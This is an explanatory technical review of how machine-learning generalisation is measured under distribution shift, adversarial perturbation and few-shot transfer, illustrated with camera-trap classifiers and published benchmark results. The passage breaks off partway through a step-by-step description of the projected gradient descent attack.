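# Independent axes of generalisation in machine learning: distribution shift, adversarial robustness and few-shot transfer

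## What generalisation means and what a test score measures

Generalisation in machine learning is the ability of a trained system to give correct answers on inputs that were not in its training data. Researchers measure it by testing a system on data from a changed source, on inputs that an opponent has altered to cause mistakes, or on a new task for which it gets only a few examples. A system can do well on one of these tests and badly on another, and researchers disagree about how strongly results on the three are correlated. All three tests build on the ordinary test score, which measures something narrower than it seems to.

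A classifier is a function that takes an input and returns one label from a fixed list. For example, a wildlife classifier might take a photograph from a camera trap and return a species, such as badger, roe deer or red fox. Camera traps are fixed cameras that ecologists leave in woods and fields, and they fire when something warm or moving passes. The classifier contains many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training means running labelled photographs through the classifier and repeatedly making small changes to the weights so that it gets fewer answers wrong.

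A high score on the training photographs proves little, because a model with enough weights can memorise them. Researchers therefore set aside some labelled photographs, called the test set, before training begins. The held-out score is the share of these that the finished classifier gets right.

### In-distribution accuracy

The quantity that the held-out score estimates is

$$\mathrm{acc}_D(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\mathbf{1}\{f(x)=y\}\big].$$

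Here $f$ is the classifier, $x$ a photograph and $y$ its correct label. The distribution $D$ describes a source of data by giving every possible pair of photograph and label a probability, and $(x,y)\sim D$ means that the pair is drawn at random from $D$. The term $\mathbf{1}\{f(x)=y\}$ equals 1 when the classifier is right and 0 when it is wrong, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over infinitely many draws. So $\mathrm{acc}_D(f)$ is the chance that the classifier correctly labels a photograph drawn from $D$. When $D$ is the source of the training data, this is called in-distribution (ID) accuracy.

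A model's expected performance on a distribution has to be estimated from a finite test set. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, give three conditions that together justify this estimate: the test data are independent of the model, they are independent draws from one distribution, and there are enough of them. The last is usually the easiest to meet. With 5,000 independent photographs and an accuracy of 90%, the 95% margin of error is under one percentage point.

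The other two conditions are easy to break by accident, as camera traps show. One badger walking past can trigger a burst of near-identical frames, which don't count as independent tests. Fergus (2026), in *Standing on Open Shoulders*, tested a classifier of British wildlife on 20,212 images from only 5,579 sequences, so the margins of error had to come from resampling whole sequences. Independence from the model was also nearly lost, because 1,039 of the 21,640 images first set aside as an outside test were exact copies of files already in the project's archive, 954 of them among the training images. Fergus removed every sequence that contained a copy.

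Even when all three conditions hold, the score measures performance only on $D$. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) write in *Accuracy on the Line* that a small test error certifies performance on new samples from "exactly the same distribution" as the training set. Using a held-out score to predict performance in use requires the same-source assumption, that the photographs met in use will come from the same source as the test photographs. The score can't test this assumption, because a random split makes the training and test data alike by construction. This makes the estimate sound, but it also excludes data from any other source.

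*Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) shows how much depends on the assumption. It trained a classifier on photographs from ten camera locations in the American Southwest. The classifier got 19.06% of animal photographs wrong on other days at the same locations, and 41.04% wrong at nine new locations in the same region with the same species. Cropping each photograph to the animal reduced these error rates to 8.14% and 19.56%, but the rate at new locations was still more than double. The overall mix of species was similar in the two groups, so a change in the mix probably does not explain the higher error at new locations.

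Current classifiers are much better, and the problem is smaller but not gone. Fergus reports a macro-F1 score of 0.991 on held-out crops from the project's own archive and 88.8% accuracy on photographs that volunteers contributed to a separate British collection, where a later version of the classifier reached 90.6%. Subtracting one figure from the other would be wrong because they measure different things. Macro-F1 combines missed animals and false alarms for each species and then averages over species, while the accuracy is calculated over whole images, including empty frames.

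### Core and spurious features

A different hillside matters, even if the badger is the same, partly because a fixed camera photographs the same bushes for months. If badgers frequent one camera and deer another, the bushes predict the label, and the model will learn to use anything that does.

Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, call a visual feature core if it is always part of the object, and spurious if it is likely to occur alongside the object but isn't part of it. In an image of a badger near a bush, the badger's striped face is core and the bush is spurious. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) gives a more formal definition, based on training and deployment data instead of the object. A feature is spurious if it adds information about the label, beyond what the core features give, in training but not in deployment.

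The two definitions can conflict. If the classifier will only run at the cameras that supplied its training photographs, and the animals keep to their habits, the bush remains informative and the 2026 definition does not count it as spurious. The 2026 definition seems more useful for thinking about generalisation, because it shows that relying on a feature is a mistake only relative to a particular change in the source of the data.

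A held-out test from the training source cannot reveal that a model relies on a feature that predicts the label only in that source. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a toy example in which a network had to distinguish stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new images with the same layout but fell to chance when the positions changed, because it had learned location and ignored shape. A rule based on shape would also have passed the first test, so that test's score cannot show which rule the network learned.

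The same thing happens with real photographs. Singla and Feizi tested a widely used classifier by adding noise to selected regions of images from ImageNet, a large standard collection of labelled photographs. For the class "drake", adding noise to any one of the spurious features lowered accuracy by more than 40%, while adding it to any one of the core features lowered accuracy by less than 5%.

### Three changes to the ordinary test

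The ordinary test uses unaltered photographs from one source and one list of species. Each axis is a way of testing generalisation that changes one of these three conditions and has its own definition and score.

Under distribution shift, the classifier labels photographs from a different source, such as cameras in another valley, with no further training. The share it labels correctly is its out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy. In a test of adversarial robustness, an opponent may alter each photograph within limits set by a threat model, and the score is the classifier's accuracy on the resulting photographs. In few-shot transfer, the classifier is tested on a new task, such as identifying the birds of another continent, after learning from a handful of labelled photographs of each species.

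Distribution shift and few-shot transfer can look alike, since both involve unfamiliar data. In *On Robustness and Transferability of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Djolonga, Yung and colleagues (2020) distinguish them by whether the model can adapt using data from the target, which a transfer test allows and a distribution shift test does not. Transfer tasks can therefore differ much more from the training data.

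### Pre-training and fine-tuning

A few photographs of each species are far too few to train a model from scratch to recognise thirty bird species, so training is usually done in two steps. Pre-training fits a model to a large general dataset. Fine-tuning then trains the resulting weights further on a smaller, specific dataset.

The British classifier is a typical example. Fergus took an open model for European wildlife, built on a network pre-trained on a very large collection of unlabelled images, and replaced its final layer with an untrained one for 28 British classes. Fergus first trained only that layer, then also trained the last 4 of the network's 24 main blocks, at a far lower learning rate to avoid undoing the pre-training. The whole run took 48 minutes on one graphics processor.

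Pre-training makes the phrase "training source" ambiguous, because the model has trained on data from two sources. Miller and colleagues reserve "ID" for the source of the task-specific data, and most later work makes sense if "ID" is read that way.

Researchers can also use the pre-trained model without fine-tuning, which they call zero-shot use. In *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition*, Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026) tried this at 546 camera traps with BioCLIP 2, a model that can name more than 800,000 species. Its accuracy was above 90% at 161 of the traps and between 50% and 80% at another 162.

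Naive fine-tuning made the problem worse. When Jeon and colleagues fine-tuned on all the photographs a camera had taken so far and tested on that camera's next period, average accuracy across the twenty cameras they list individually fell from 75.8% to 53.2%. A more careful method, which adjusts fewer weights and compensates for rare species, raised it to 82.2%. They attribute the drop to scarce and imbalanced data, and to changes in seasons, vegetation and animal populations between periods. So even the photographs from a stationary camera do not come from a single fixed $D$.

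### Three senses of "independent"

The claim that the three axes are independent can mean three different things, and evidence for one meaning can be poor evidence for another.

The weakest claim is that the three scores are defined to measure different things, so a model could in principle score high on one and low on another. This is close to trivially true, except that high adversarial robustness guarantees high accuracy on unaltered photographs from the same source, because an opponent who may leave a photograph unaltered can never raise accuracy above its ordinary level. There is no such guarantee between accuracy in another valley and the ability to learn new birds.

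A stronger claim is that some changes to how a model is built or trained move one score but not another. The simplest examples compare ID with OOD accuracy. Fergus repeated the fine-tuning with the same data and recipe but a newer pre-trained network. The held-out score barely moved, from 0.993 to 0.994, while accuracy on the volunteers' photographs rose from 87.9% to 90.3%, averaged over three runs. This result calls for caution because the held-out score had almost no room to rise, and because the gain disappeared on a stricter subset of 1,850 images from contributors with no photographs found in the archive.

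*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) trained models that differed only in trivial choices such as the random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of training. The models had similar held-out scores, but their results on purpose-built stress tests diverged. The paper attributes this to the fact that many different classifiers fit the training source about equally well, and nothing in the training procedure favours one that will also work elsewhere.

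The same intervention can have different effects on different datasets. When Miller and colleagues started from models pre-trained on ImageNet, the relation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy changed for wildlife photographs. For satellite images, both accuracies improved but the relation between them stayed the same.

The third claim, a statistical one, is that the scores are uncorrelated across a population of models. If we plot each model as a point, with one score on each axis, the correlation coefficient measures how closely the points follow a straight line. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means there is no linear trend. It doesn't measure how high the scores are. If every model lost exactly twenty points in the new valley, the correlation would still be 1.

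Rank correlation measures how closely the two scores agree on the order of the models, without assuming a linear relationship. Spearman's coefficient is the Pearson correlation of the ranks. Kendall's coefficient is the share of model pairs that have the same order under both scores minus the share that have opposite orders. In the example from *Correlation analysis in clinical and experimental studies*, a value of 0.60 means that 80% of pairs agree and 20% disagree.

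Either kind can mislead when a third quantity drives both scores. Better classifiers tend to be better at most things, so a population that runs from feeble to excellent will show a correlation between almost any two tests. Adjusted correlation is the correlation that remains once ID accuracy has been accounted for. The standard method predicts each score from ID accuracy with a straight line, keeps what the prediction missed, and correlates the leftovers. If $r_{AB}$ is the correlation between scores $A$ and $B$, and $r_{AC}$ and $r_{BC}$ are their correlations with ID accuracy $C$, the result is

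$$r_{AB\cdot C} = \frac{r_{AB}-r_{AC}\,r_{BC}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{AC}^2)(1-r_{BC}^2)}}.$$

Two scores that correlate at 0.7 with each other and at 0.8 each with ID accuracy have an adjusted correlation of only about 0.17.

Djolonga and colleagues found a drop of this sort in 39 image models. The correlation between average accuracy under distribution shift and average transfer performance was 0.73, but it fell to 0.12 after they subtracted ImageNet accuracy from accuracy under shift. Their method is cruder than the standard one because it assumes that accuracy under shift rises one point for each point of ImageNet accuracy, and because it leaves the transfer score unadjusted. The 0.12 is therefore best read as a weak correlation, not a precise value. It also describes only the models they tested. If every score rises with model size in a sample, the scores can correlate strongly even if a training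 method absent from that sample would raise only one of them.

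## Distribution shift: accuracy on data unlike the training data

The test for distribution shift is closer to the ordinary test than those for the other two axes. Researchers score the same trained model on held-out data from its training source $D$ and from a different source $D'$. Most disagreement about this axis is over how to interpret the two scores together.

The comparison works only if both test sets use the same labels. ObjectNet, a collection of photographs of objects in varied scenes, shares 113 classes with ImageNet, so *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) computes both accuracies on only those classes. The paper also uses shifted test sets whose labels people had checked, and cites an experiment in which people scored about equally well on ImageNet and on a shifted version of it. Without that human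 comparison, a model's lower score might only mean that the new pictures are harder for everyone.

Classical theory does little to predict the size of the drop. Miller and colleagues describe its guarantees as having the form $|\mathrm{acc}_D(f)-\mathrm{acc}_{D'}(f)|\le d(D,D')$, where $d$ measures how far apart the distributions $D$ and $D'$ are. If $d$ is 0.3, a model with 90% ID accuracy may score anywhere from 60% to 100% on the other distribution, and only experiments can show where in that range real models fall.

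### Kinds of shift

Sometimes the inputs change while the rule that connects them to labels stays roughly the same. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues, 2020) introduced a benchmark for this called StreetView StoreFronts, in which a model must name the type of business from a photograph of its front. The training photographs were taken in the United States, Mexico and Canada in 2019, and each shifted test set changes one thing. A standard network got 27.2% wrong on test photographs from the same source as the training data, 28.6% with an older camera, about 28% on photographs from earlier years, and 56.7% on photographs from France. Distribution shift therefore includes changes that barely affect accuracy and changes that greatly reduce it.

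The label frequencies can also change while each class looks the same as before. Suppose a classifier recognises 95% of deer and 60% of badgers. Its accuracy is 88% in a valley where four animals in five are deer, and 67% where four in five are badgers. Such a change can also raise accuracy. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), a paper on pre-trained models for tabular data, discusses the Adult Income dataset with women as the shifted group. High incomes are rarer in that group, so a model that always answers "low income" can match or beat its in-distribution accuracy there. The groups probably differ in more than income, so this example is not purely a change in label frequencies.

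A third kind of shift breaks a correlation between the label and some other feature. The usual benchmark is Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits whose colours correlate with their labels in training. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a two-class analogue in which colour agrees with the label with probability $p$ in training and $1-p$ in the shifted test. At $p=0.98$, an ordinary model approached 99% accuracy in training but fell to 14% under the shift, far below the 50% expected from random guessing, because it relied on colour, which now usually indicated the wrong class. A model that used only shape stayed near 85% on both.

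Researchers can also create a shift artificially. ImageNet-C applies 15 synthetic corruptions, such as noise, defocus and simulated fog, to ImageNet's test photographs at five strengths. The corruptions are easy to apply and exactly repeatable, and the images keep their original labels.

The last kind of shift arises when researchers collect a dataset again using the original procedure. ImageNet-V2 is a new test set made this way, and Hendrycks and colleagues report that accuracy on it was 11 to 14 percentage points lower across a wide range of networks. They cite a re-analysis that attributes most of the drop to statistical bias in how the new images were selected and estimates the remainder at 3.6 points.

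These kinds of shift overlap in practice. Moving a camera trap to a new valley changes the inputs, probably changes the mix of species, and breaks any link between a particular bush and badgers.

### Accuracy on the line

Miller and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models and plotted each as a point, with ID accuracy on one axis and OOD accuracy on the other. They rescaled both axes with the probit function $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. It sends 50% to 0, 84% to about 1 and 97.7% to about 2, and so spreads out the crowded region near 100%. On these axes, the points for many pairs of datasets lay close to a line

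$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{D'}(f)) \approx a\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_D(f)) + b.$$

$R^2$ measures the fit as the share of the variation in rescaled OOD accuracy that the line accounts for. In the table, CIFAR-10 is a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and Camelyon17 is a set of tissue images from different hospitals, which a model must label as tumour or healthy.

| Training source | Shifted source | $R^2$ |
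|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a re-collected version | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | the same images with simulated fog | 0.990 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | satellite images, 2016–2018 | 0.984 |
| Camera traps | new camera traps, pre-trained models | 0.881 |
| Camera traps | new camera traps, models trained from scratch | 0.536 |
| CIFAR-10 | the same images with Gaussian noise | 0.44 |
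| Camelyon17 | a hospital absent from training | no precise line |

Where the fit was good, the type of model mattered surprisingly little. Nearest-neighbour classifiers and random forests, both much older methods, fell on the same CIFAR-10 line as modern neural networks. Stopping training early or using only 1% of the training images just moved a model along the line.

A simple theoretical case shows how a line can arise. Let the inputs of two classes form round Gaussian clouds in $d$ dimensions, with centres at $\mu$ and $-\mu$ and spread $\sigma$. A linear classifier with weights $\theta$ is right with probability

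$$\mathrm{acc}_D = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\theta\cdot\mu}{\sigma\lVert\theta\rVert}\right).$$

Now let the shift turn $\mu$ into $\alpha\mu+\beta\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is a random direction, and $\sigma$ into $\gamma\sigma$. If we substitute these values and apply the probit function, we get

$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{D'}) = \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_D) + \frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\,\frac{\theta\cdot\Delta}{\lVert\theta\rVert}.$$

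In high dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any fixed one, so the last term shrinks like $1/\sqrt d$ and leaves a line with slope $\alpha/\gamma$. The argument depends on $\Delta$ being independent of $\theta$. A model can lie above the line if its pre-training data contain information about the shift. If an adversary who knows the model chooses $\Delta$, the last term can be large and the relation can fail completely.

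The theory also explains why the linear fit is weak for Gaussian noise. It predicts a line when the shift scales the data's pattern of variation up or down, which noise of equal variance in all directions doesn't do. When Miller and colleagues instead added noise with the same covariance as CIFAR-10 images, $R^2$ rose from 0.44 to 0.93. They have no comparable explanation for Camelyon17, where models with 95% ID accuracy scored from about 50% (chance) to 95% at the new hospital.

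Almost all of these models score lower on the shifted source. Training on the ID source seems to cause part of the drop. When Miller and colleagues applied ImageNet models zero-shot (without fine-tuning) to CIFAR-10 and its re-collected version, the points formed a different line, closer to equal accuracy on both. However, CLIP, a model pre-trained on images with captions, lay only slightly above the ordinary line. The rest of the drop probably occurs because the new images are harder for current methods.

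### Effective robustness

If models with higher ID accuracy also tend to have higher OOD accuracy, a gain in OOD accuracy may only reflect a gain in ID accuracy. Taori and colleagues illustrate the problem with two models, one whose accuracy falls from 80% to 75% under the shift and another whose accuracy falls from 90% to 76%. The second model has the higher OOD accuracy, even though it loses 14 points and the first loses 5.

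Their remedy is to compare each model with ordinary models of the same ID accuracy. Effective robustness is

$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_{D'}(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_D(f)),$$

where $\beta$ is now the OOD accuracy that the fitted line predicts. (Taori and colleagues fit it on a logit scale, which behaves much like the probit.) Suppose the line has slope 0.9 and intercept −0.25 on the probit scale. An ID accuracy of 80% becomes 0.84, the line gives 0.51, and converting back gives 69.4%. The first model's effective robustness is therefore 75 − 69.4 = 5.6 points. For the second, 90% becomes 1.28, the line gives 0.90 and the prediction is 81.7%, so its effective robustness is −5.7 points. Even so, anyone who had to deploy one of the two on the shifted source should take the second, which is still a point more accurate there.

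A training method can raise effective robustness, $\rho$, while lowering OOD accuracy. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the change in OOD accuracy that a method causes. On a test built from neighbouring video frames, models trained against adversarial attacks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points but an average relative robustness of −8.5 points.

Across 204 ImageNet models, most methods intended to improve robustness left effective robustness on natural shifts near zero. Training on much more data was the main exception, with gains of one or two points on ImageNet-V2, but it did not help reliably. One network trained on 300 million images had an effective robustness of −0.23 points. Robustness to synthetic corruptions was also a poor predictor of effective robustness on ImageNet-V2, with a correlation of 0.24.

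Adjusting for ID accuracy can change the apparent effect of model size. *CNS-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of image classifiers under shifts of graded strength, found that larger models had higher OOD accuracy. Within one family of models, however, the correlation between size and OOD accuracy was −0.358 after adjusting for ID accuracy, so the larger models did better because they were better classifiers in general.

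*What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026) instead uses "effective robustness" to mean OOD accuracy divided by ID accuracy, and notes the conflict in terminology. A model exactly on the line in the example above has $\rho=0$ at every ID accuracy, but its ratio rises from 0.87 at 80% ID accuracy to 0.91 at 90%. The more accurate model would therefore seem more robust by the ratio, although the line already predicts its higher OOD accuracy.

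### Flat and inverse relations

Despite the lines, improving ID accuracy does not always improve OOD accuracy. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) looked for exceptions, starting with Camelyon17. They took ten networks that differed only in their random seed, froze everything except the last layer, and retrained that layer for between one and ten passes through the data, with ten seeds each. For nearly all the networks, the versions with higher ID accuracy had lower OOD accuracy.

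The range of in-distribution (ID) accuracies was narrow, so the researchers widened it by training 24 copies of the last layer together, with a penalty when copies relied on the same features. The decline in out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy then became obvious. For some networks, OOD accuracy rose with ID accuracy up to a peak, then fell as ID accuracy kept rising.

Earlier studies could easily miss this. When Teney and colleagues pooled the ten networks and kept only the versions with ten passes of training, the data formed a vertical line because the models had similar ID accuracy but widely varying OOD accuracy. Wenzel and colleagues had reported that pattern for Camelyon17 in a broader survey. The common practice of keeping only the models with the best ID accuracy has a similar effect, because it discards models with somewhat lower ID accuracy but higher OOD accuracy.

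Teney and colleagues found some degree of inverse relation in four of five further datasets. They suggest informally that mild shifts produce rising lines, larger shifts produce vertical lines or shapeless clouds, and the most severe shifts produce declines or a flat line on which every model does badly.

Spurious features can make even a very simple model less accurate on shifted data. Suppose a model must predict a number $y$ with variance 1 from one spurious feature, $x=y+\alpha\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is noise with variance 1. If $\alpha=0.1$ in training, $x$ is almost a copy of $y$, the best weight on it is 0.99, and the average squared error is 0.01. If $\alpha=2$ when the model is used, the same weight gives an error of 3.9. A model that ignored $x$ and always guessed the mean would have an error of 1 in both cases. Teney and colleagues prove more generally that, for linear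 models, adding a spurious feature lowers ID error and raises OOD error if the noise changes enough.

They do not estimate how common inverse relations are. Their evidence is compatible with Miller's lines, which cover a much wider range of ID accuracy. Replacing a poor model with a good one usually raises accuracy on both sources, but the last small gain in ID accuracy may lower OOD accuracy. An OOD average can also hide subsets of the test set on which the relation is reversed.

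*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) identifies one cause as wrong labels in the training data combined with nuisance features (features irrelevant to the task). A model that fits every training example has to fit the mislabelled ones too. The relevant features indicate the correct label, so the model can fit a wrong one only by putting weight on nuisance features. This may barely reduce accuracy on data from the training source, but accuracy will fall under a shift that changes those features.

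Their theorem makes the second half of this precise for linear classifiers. Suppose the model gives weight to $k$ nuisance features, each weight having a size between $\tau$ and $M$. Suppose also that the shift moves these features by random amounts with spread $\sigma$, and that on average it pushes against the model's weights with strength $\gamma$. Let $C$ be the largest score that the model gives to any input it labels positive, with $C\le\tau\gamma k$. Then the shift flips a positive prediction with probability at least

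$$1-e^{-\Gamma},\qquad \Gamma=\frac{k\,(\tau\gamma-C/k)^2}{2\sigma^2M^2}.$$

With $\tau=0.1$, $M=0.2$, $\gamma=\sigma=1$ and $C=5$, this minimum is 19% for 60 nuisance features and 96% for 100. Many small weights add up because the shift pushes them in the same direction.

The theorem only gives a lower bound on OOD error, so the evidence for a negative correlation comes from experiments. On Colored MNIST, ID and OOD accuracy rose together when few labels were wrong and moved in opposite directions when many were. Sanyal and colleagues then fine-tuned more than 400 networks on satellite images in which region and label were correlated. When they corrupted labels with probability 0.5, the correlation between ID and OOD accuracy was negative among models that fitted all the training data. It was positive when the labels were clean, and weaker but still positive when the labels were noisy and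 training stopped before the model had memorised them.

Half is a high rate of label noise, and the effect was clear only with full memorisation, so the failure is probably avoidable. However, more data does not fix it, because at a fixed noise rate a larger dataset contains more wrong labels to memorise. In the linear experiments with noisy labels, more data raised ID accuracy but lowered OOD accuracy.

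### Different shifts, different remedies

So far "OOD accuracy" has meant accuracy on one shifted source at a time. Hendrycks and colleagues found that methods that help on one shift often don't help on others. Their clearest example is data augmentation, or training on altered copies of the images. ImageNet-R contains paintings, toys, embroidery and other renditions of ImageNet objects, and a standard network got 63.9% of them wrong. Combining two augmentation methods, DeepAugment and AugMix, cut this to 53.2%. On images of French storefronts, the same kind of network had an error rate of 56.7% without either method. DeepAugment raised it to 59.1%, and AugMix lowered it only to 55.4%.

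A plausible reason is that these augmentations scramble texture, which teaches a network to rely less on it. That helps with a painting of a dog, but is little use when French shops are built differently from those in the training images. Pre-training on about ten times more labelled images helped with corruptions and naturally blurry photographs, but barely helped with renditions.

Hendrycks and colleagues presented these results as evidence against an early version of the study by Taori and colleagues, because a method that helps with synthetic corruptions had also helped with a natural shift. Taori and colleagues later examined the combined augmentation on ImageNet-R and found an effective robustness of 11.2 points. The two groups seem to agree on that measurement, but they still disagree about how far a result on one natural shift generalises to others.

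Pre-training can also make it unclear whether a test set differs from the training data. A network pre-trained on a billion Instagram images misclassified 24.2% of the renditions in ImageNet-R, compared with 57.5% without that pre-training. But Instagram has many pictures of drawings and toys, so the network may have already seen similar images.

Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, made the comparison more systematic. They describe each image by its attributes, such as shape and colour, and treat a shift as a change in how often combinations of attributes occur. In the training data for their experiments, an attribute was correlated with the label, or some of its values were rare or missing. They trained more than 85,000 models to test 19 methods on six datasets.

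When the correlation no longer held, training a second network to change the images' attributes worked best. Pre-training was best when some values were rare. When values were missing, it was best on the synthetic datasets but not on Camelyon17 or camera traps. Results also depended on details of the task. Random colour changes were essential on two synthetic datasets but harmful on tissue slides. In one synthetic dataset, every method was perfectly accurate on unseen shapes when the task was to name the colour, but not on unseen colours when the task was to name the shape. Wiles and colleagues conclude that nobody can pick the best method from the dataset alone.

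### Results from 2025 and 2026

Those image studies are several years old and their models are weak by current standards, but their main conclusion has held up in newer benchmarks. Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, trained 7,402 networks on tasks that combine inputs such as video, sound and text. They compared eight methods designed for unfamiliar sources with plain training on the pooled data, and gave all of them the same tuning.

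In sentiment classification, plain training reached 65.6% accuracy, the best special method reached 66.6%, and a reference model trained on the target source reached 75.2%. The gain was larger in motor fault diagnosis, where the best special method reached 78.2% and plain training 69.9%, but the reference model reached 99.9%. The methods also ranked differently across tasks. The one that came first in recognising kitchen activities from video and sound came last in motor fault diagnosis, below plain training.

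Predicting the drop in accuracy would help even if no method prevents it. Users rarely have labels for the data they run a model on, so several techniques estimate accuracy without labels, for instance from the model's confidence in its answers. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ten such techniques on 1,444 models and 29 shifted datasets. Most of the techniques ranked models well under synthetic corruptions, which earlier work had mostly used to test them, but they generally failed on natural shifts.

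Large pre-trained models have improved accuracy under distribution shift, but unevenly. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) reports that they do well on controlled datasets but are often less effective on real ones. Broken correlations were harder than other shifts, even several of them at once. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) took two small models that answer questions about images and fine-tuned them on cases where a spurious cue misleads. As the share of such cases in the fine-tuning data grew, the models got better at new kinds of misleading cases and worse at ordinary questions.

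Difficulty and unfamiliarity are also separate problems for models of this type. *OODBench* (2026) compared their losses on hard but ordinary photographs with their losses on OOD ones. Across models, losses on different samples of hard photographs had correlations above 0.9. The correlation between losses on hard and OOD photographs was −0.65, so the models that lost most on hard photographs tended to lose least on OOD ones.

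The same design change can have very different effects under two natural shifts. In *Benefit of Structured Representations* (2026), building rotation symmetry into an image network added 15.26 points when a model trained on one collection of pet photographs was tested on dogs from another, but 2.25 points on tissue slides from Camelyon17. The type of shift also matters in reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by acting and receiving rewards. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues found in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that methods ranked differently depending on which part of the interaction changed, such as the starting position or the reward.

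The training and test distributions are harder to define for language models. The training data are a broad mixture, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines the test distribution to include the prompts, the answer format, the scoring rule and the judge. Under that definition, changing the prompt format or the judge is a distribution shift even if the questions stay the same.

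## Adversarial robustness: accuracy against an opponent

Unlike a distribution shift, an opponent targets a particular model. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained a small network on the MNIST handwritten digits. It labelled 99.2% of unseen digits correctly, but 6.4% after a simple attack changed each pixel by at most 30% of the range from black to white.

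Random changes do much less damage than adversarial ones. Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020) explain in their review *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* that most networks withstand random noise of very large variance. A network's label for a photograph survives large changes in most directions, but a small change is enough to alter it in a few directions, which the opponent looks for. Accuracy on randomly corrupted images, such as those in ImageNet-C, is therefore a poor guide to the worst case.

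Robust accuracy is the expected share of inputs that a classifier still labels correctly under the worst allowed change:

$$\mathrm{rob}_\varepsilon(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert_p\le\varepsilon}\mathbf{1}\{f(x+\delta)=y\}\Big].$$

Here $\delta$ is the change, $\lVert\delta\rVert_p$ is its size and $\varepsilon$ is the budget, the largest size allowed. The minimum equals 1 only if the classifier is right for every allowed change, so a single change that causes a misclassification makes the photograph count as an error. With a budget of zero, the formula gives ordinary ID accuracy.

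### Threat models and norms

A threat model specifies what the opponent may change, by how much, and what the opponent knows. In the white-box setting, the opponent knows everything about the model, including its weights. In the black-box setting, the opponent can only query the model, or alter photographs to fool a different model and hope that they also fool this one.

A network's accuracy under attack depends heavily on what the attacker knows about the network. Mądry and colleagues trained a network to resist attacks on CIFAR-10, and it classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 50.0% on images they altered by using the network itself to design the attack. When they designed the same attack using an independently trained copy, the original network scored 64.2%, and when they used a copy with ordinary training, it scored 86.0%.

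The size of a change depends on the norm used to measure it. For an image, the $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any pixel value, the $\ell_2$ norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and the $\ell_1$ norm is the sum of the absolute changes. An opponent limited in $\ell_\infty$ norm can change every value slightly, while one limited in $\ell_1$ norm does best by changing a few values a lot.

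The usual CIFAR-10 perturbation budgets are 8/255 for $\ell_\infty$ and 0.5 for $\ell_2$, and each allows changes that the other rules out. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so changing all of them by 8/255 gives an $\ell_2$ size of 1.74, more than three times the $\ell_2$ budget. Changing one value by 0.5 stays within the $\ell_2$ budget but is about 16 times the $\ell_\infty$ budget.

These budgets are supposed to be small enough that the correct label never changes. They leave out many changes a real opponent could make, such as rotating a photograph or shifting its colours, so robustness within them is only a minimum requirement.

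### Why a measured score is an upper bound

Nobody computes robust accuracy exactly for a large network. Even if an opponent could change CIFAR-10 values only in whole steps of 1/255, each image would have $17^{3072}$ possible changes to check, a number with about 3,780 digits. Some exact methods avoid checking every change individually, but they do not scale to large networks. The problem is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, as Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) note in *RobustBench*.

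Researchers estimate robust accuracy by running an attack on each photograph. If the attack finds a change that causes an error, the photograph counts as a failure. If it finds nothing, a better attack might still succeed, so any attack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy.

Certified methods give a lower bound on robust accuracy by proving that no allowed change can alter the predicted label. The bounds are often very conservative, especially for networks not trained for certification. *LipNeXt* (2026) includes in its comparison a CIFAR-10 network built for certification that has 71.6% ordinary accuracy. Its certified accuracy is 64.0% at an $\ell_2$ budget of 36/255 and 49.0% at 108/255. The larger budget is about 0.42, still below the usual 0.5.

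### Projected gradient descent

The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). It uses the model's loss $L$, a number that is high when the model gives the correct label a low probability, and repeatedly changes the image to raise it. Take a pixel value of 120 on the 0–255 scale, with a budget of 8 and a step size of 2:

1. Start from a random point within the budget. The value may lie anywhere from 112 to 128, so suppose it starts at 125.
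2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel value. Its sign shows whether raising or lowering that value would increase the loss.
3. Move every value one step in the direction that increases the loss. If the sign here is positive, 125 becomes 127.
4. Project the result back into the allowed range. If the next step takes the value to 129, it goes back to 128.
5. Repeat for a fixed number of steps, then check whether the model's label is wrong.

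In symbols, one step is

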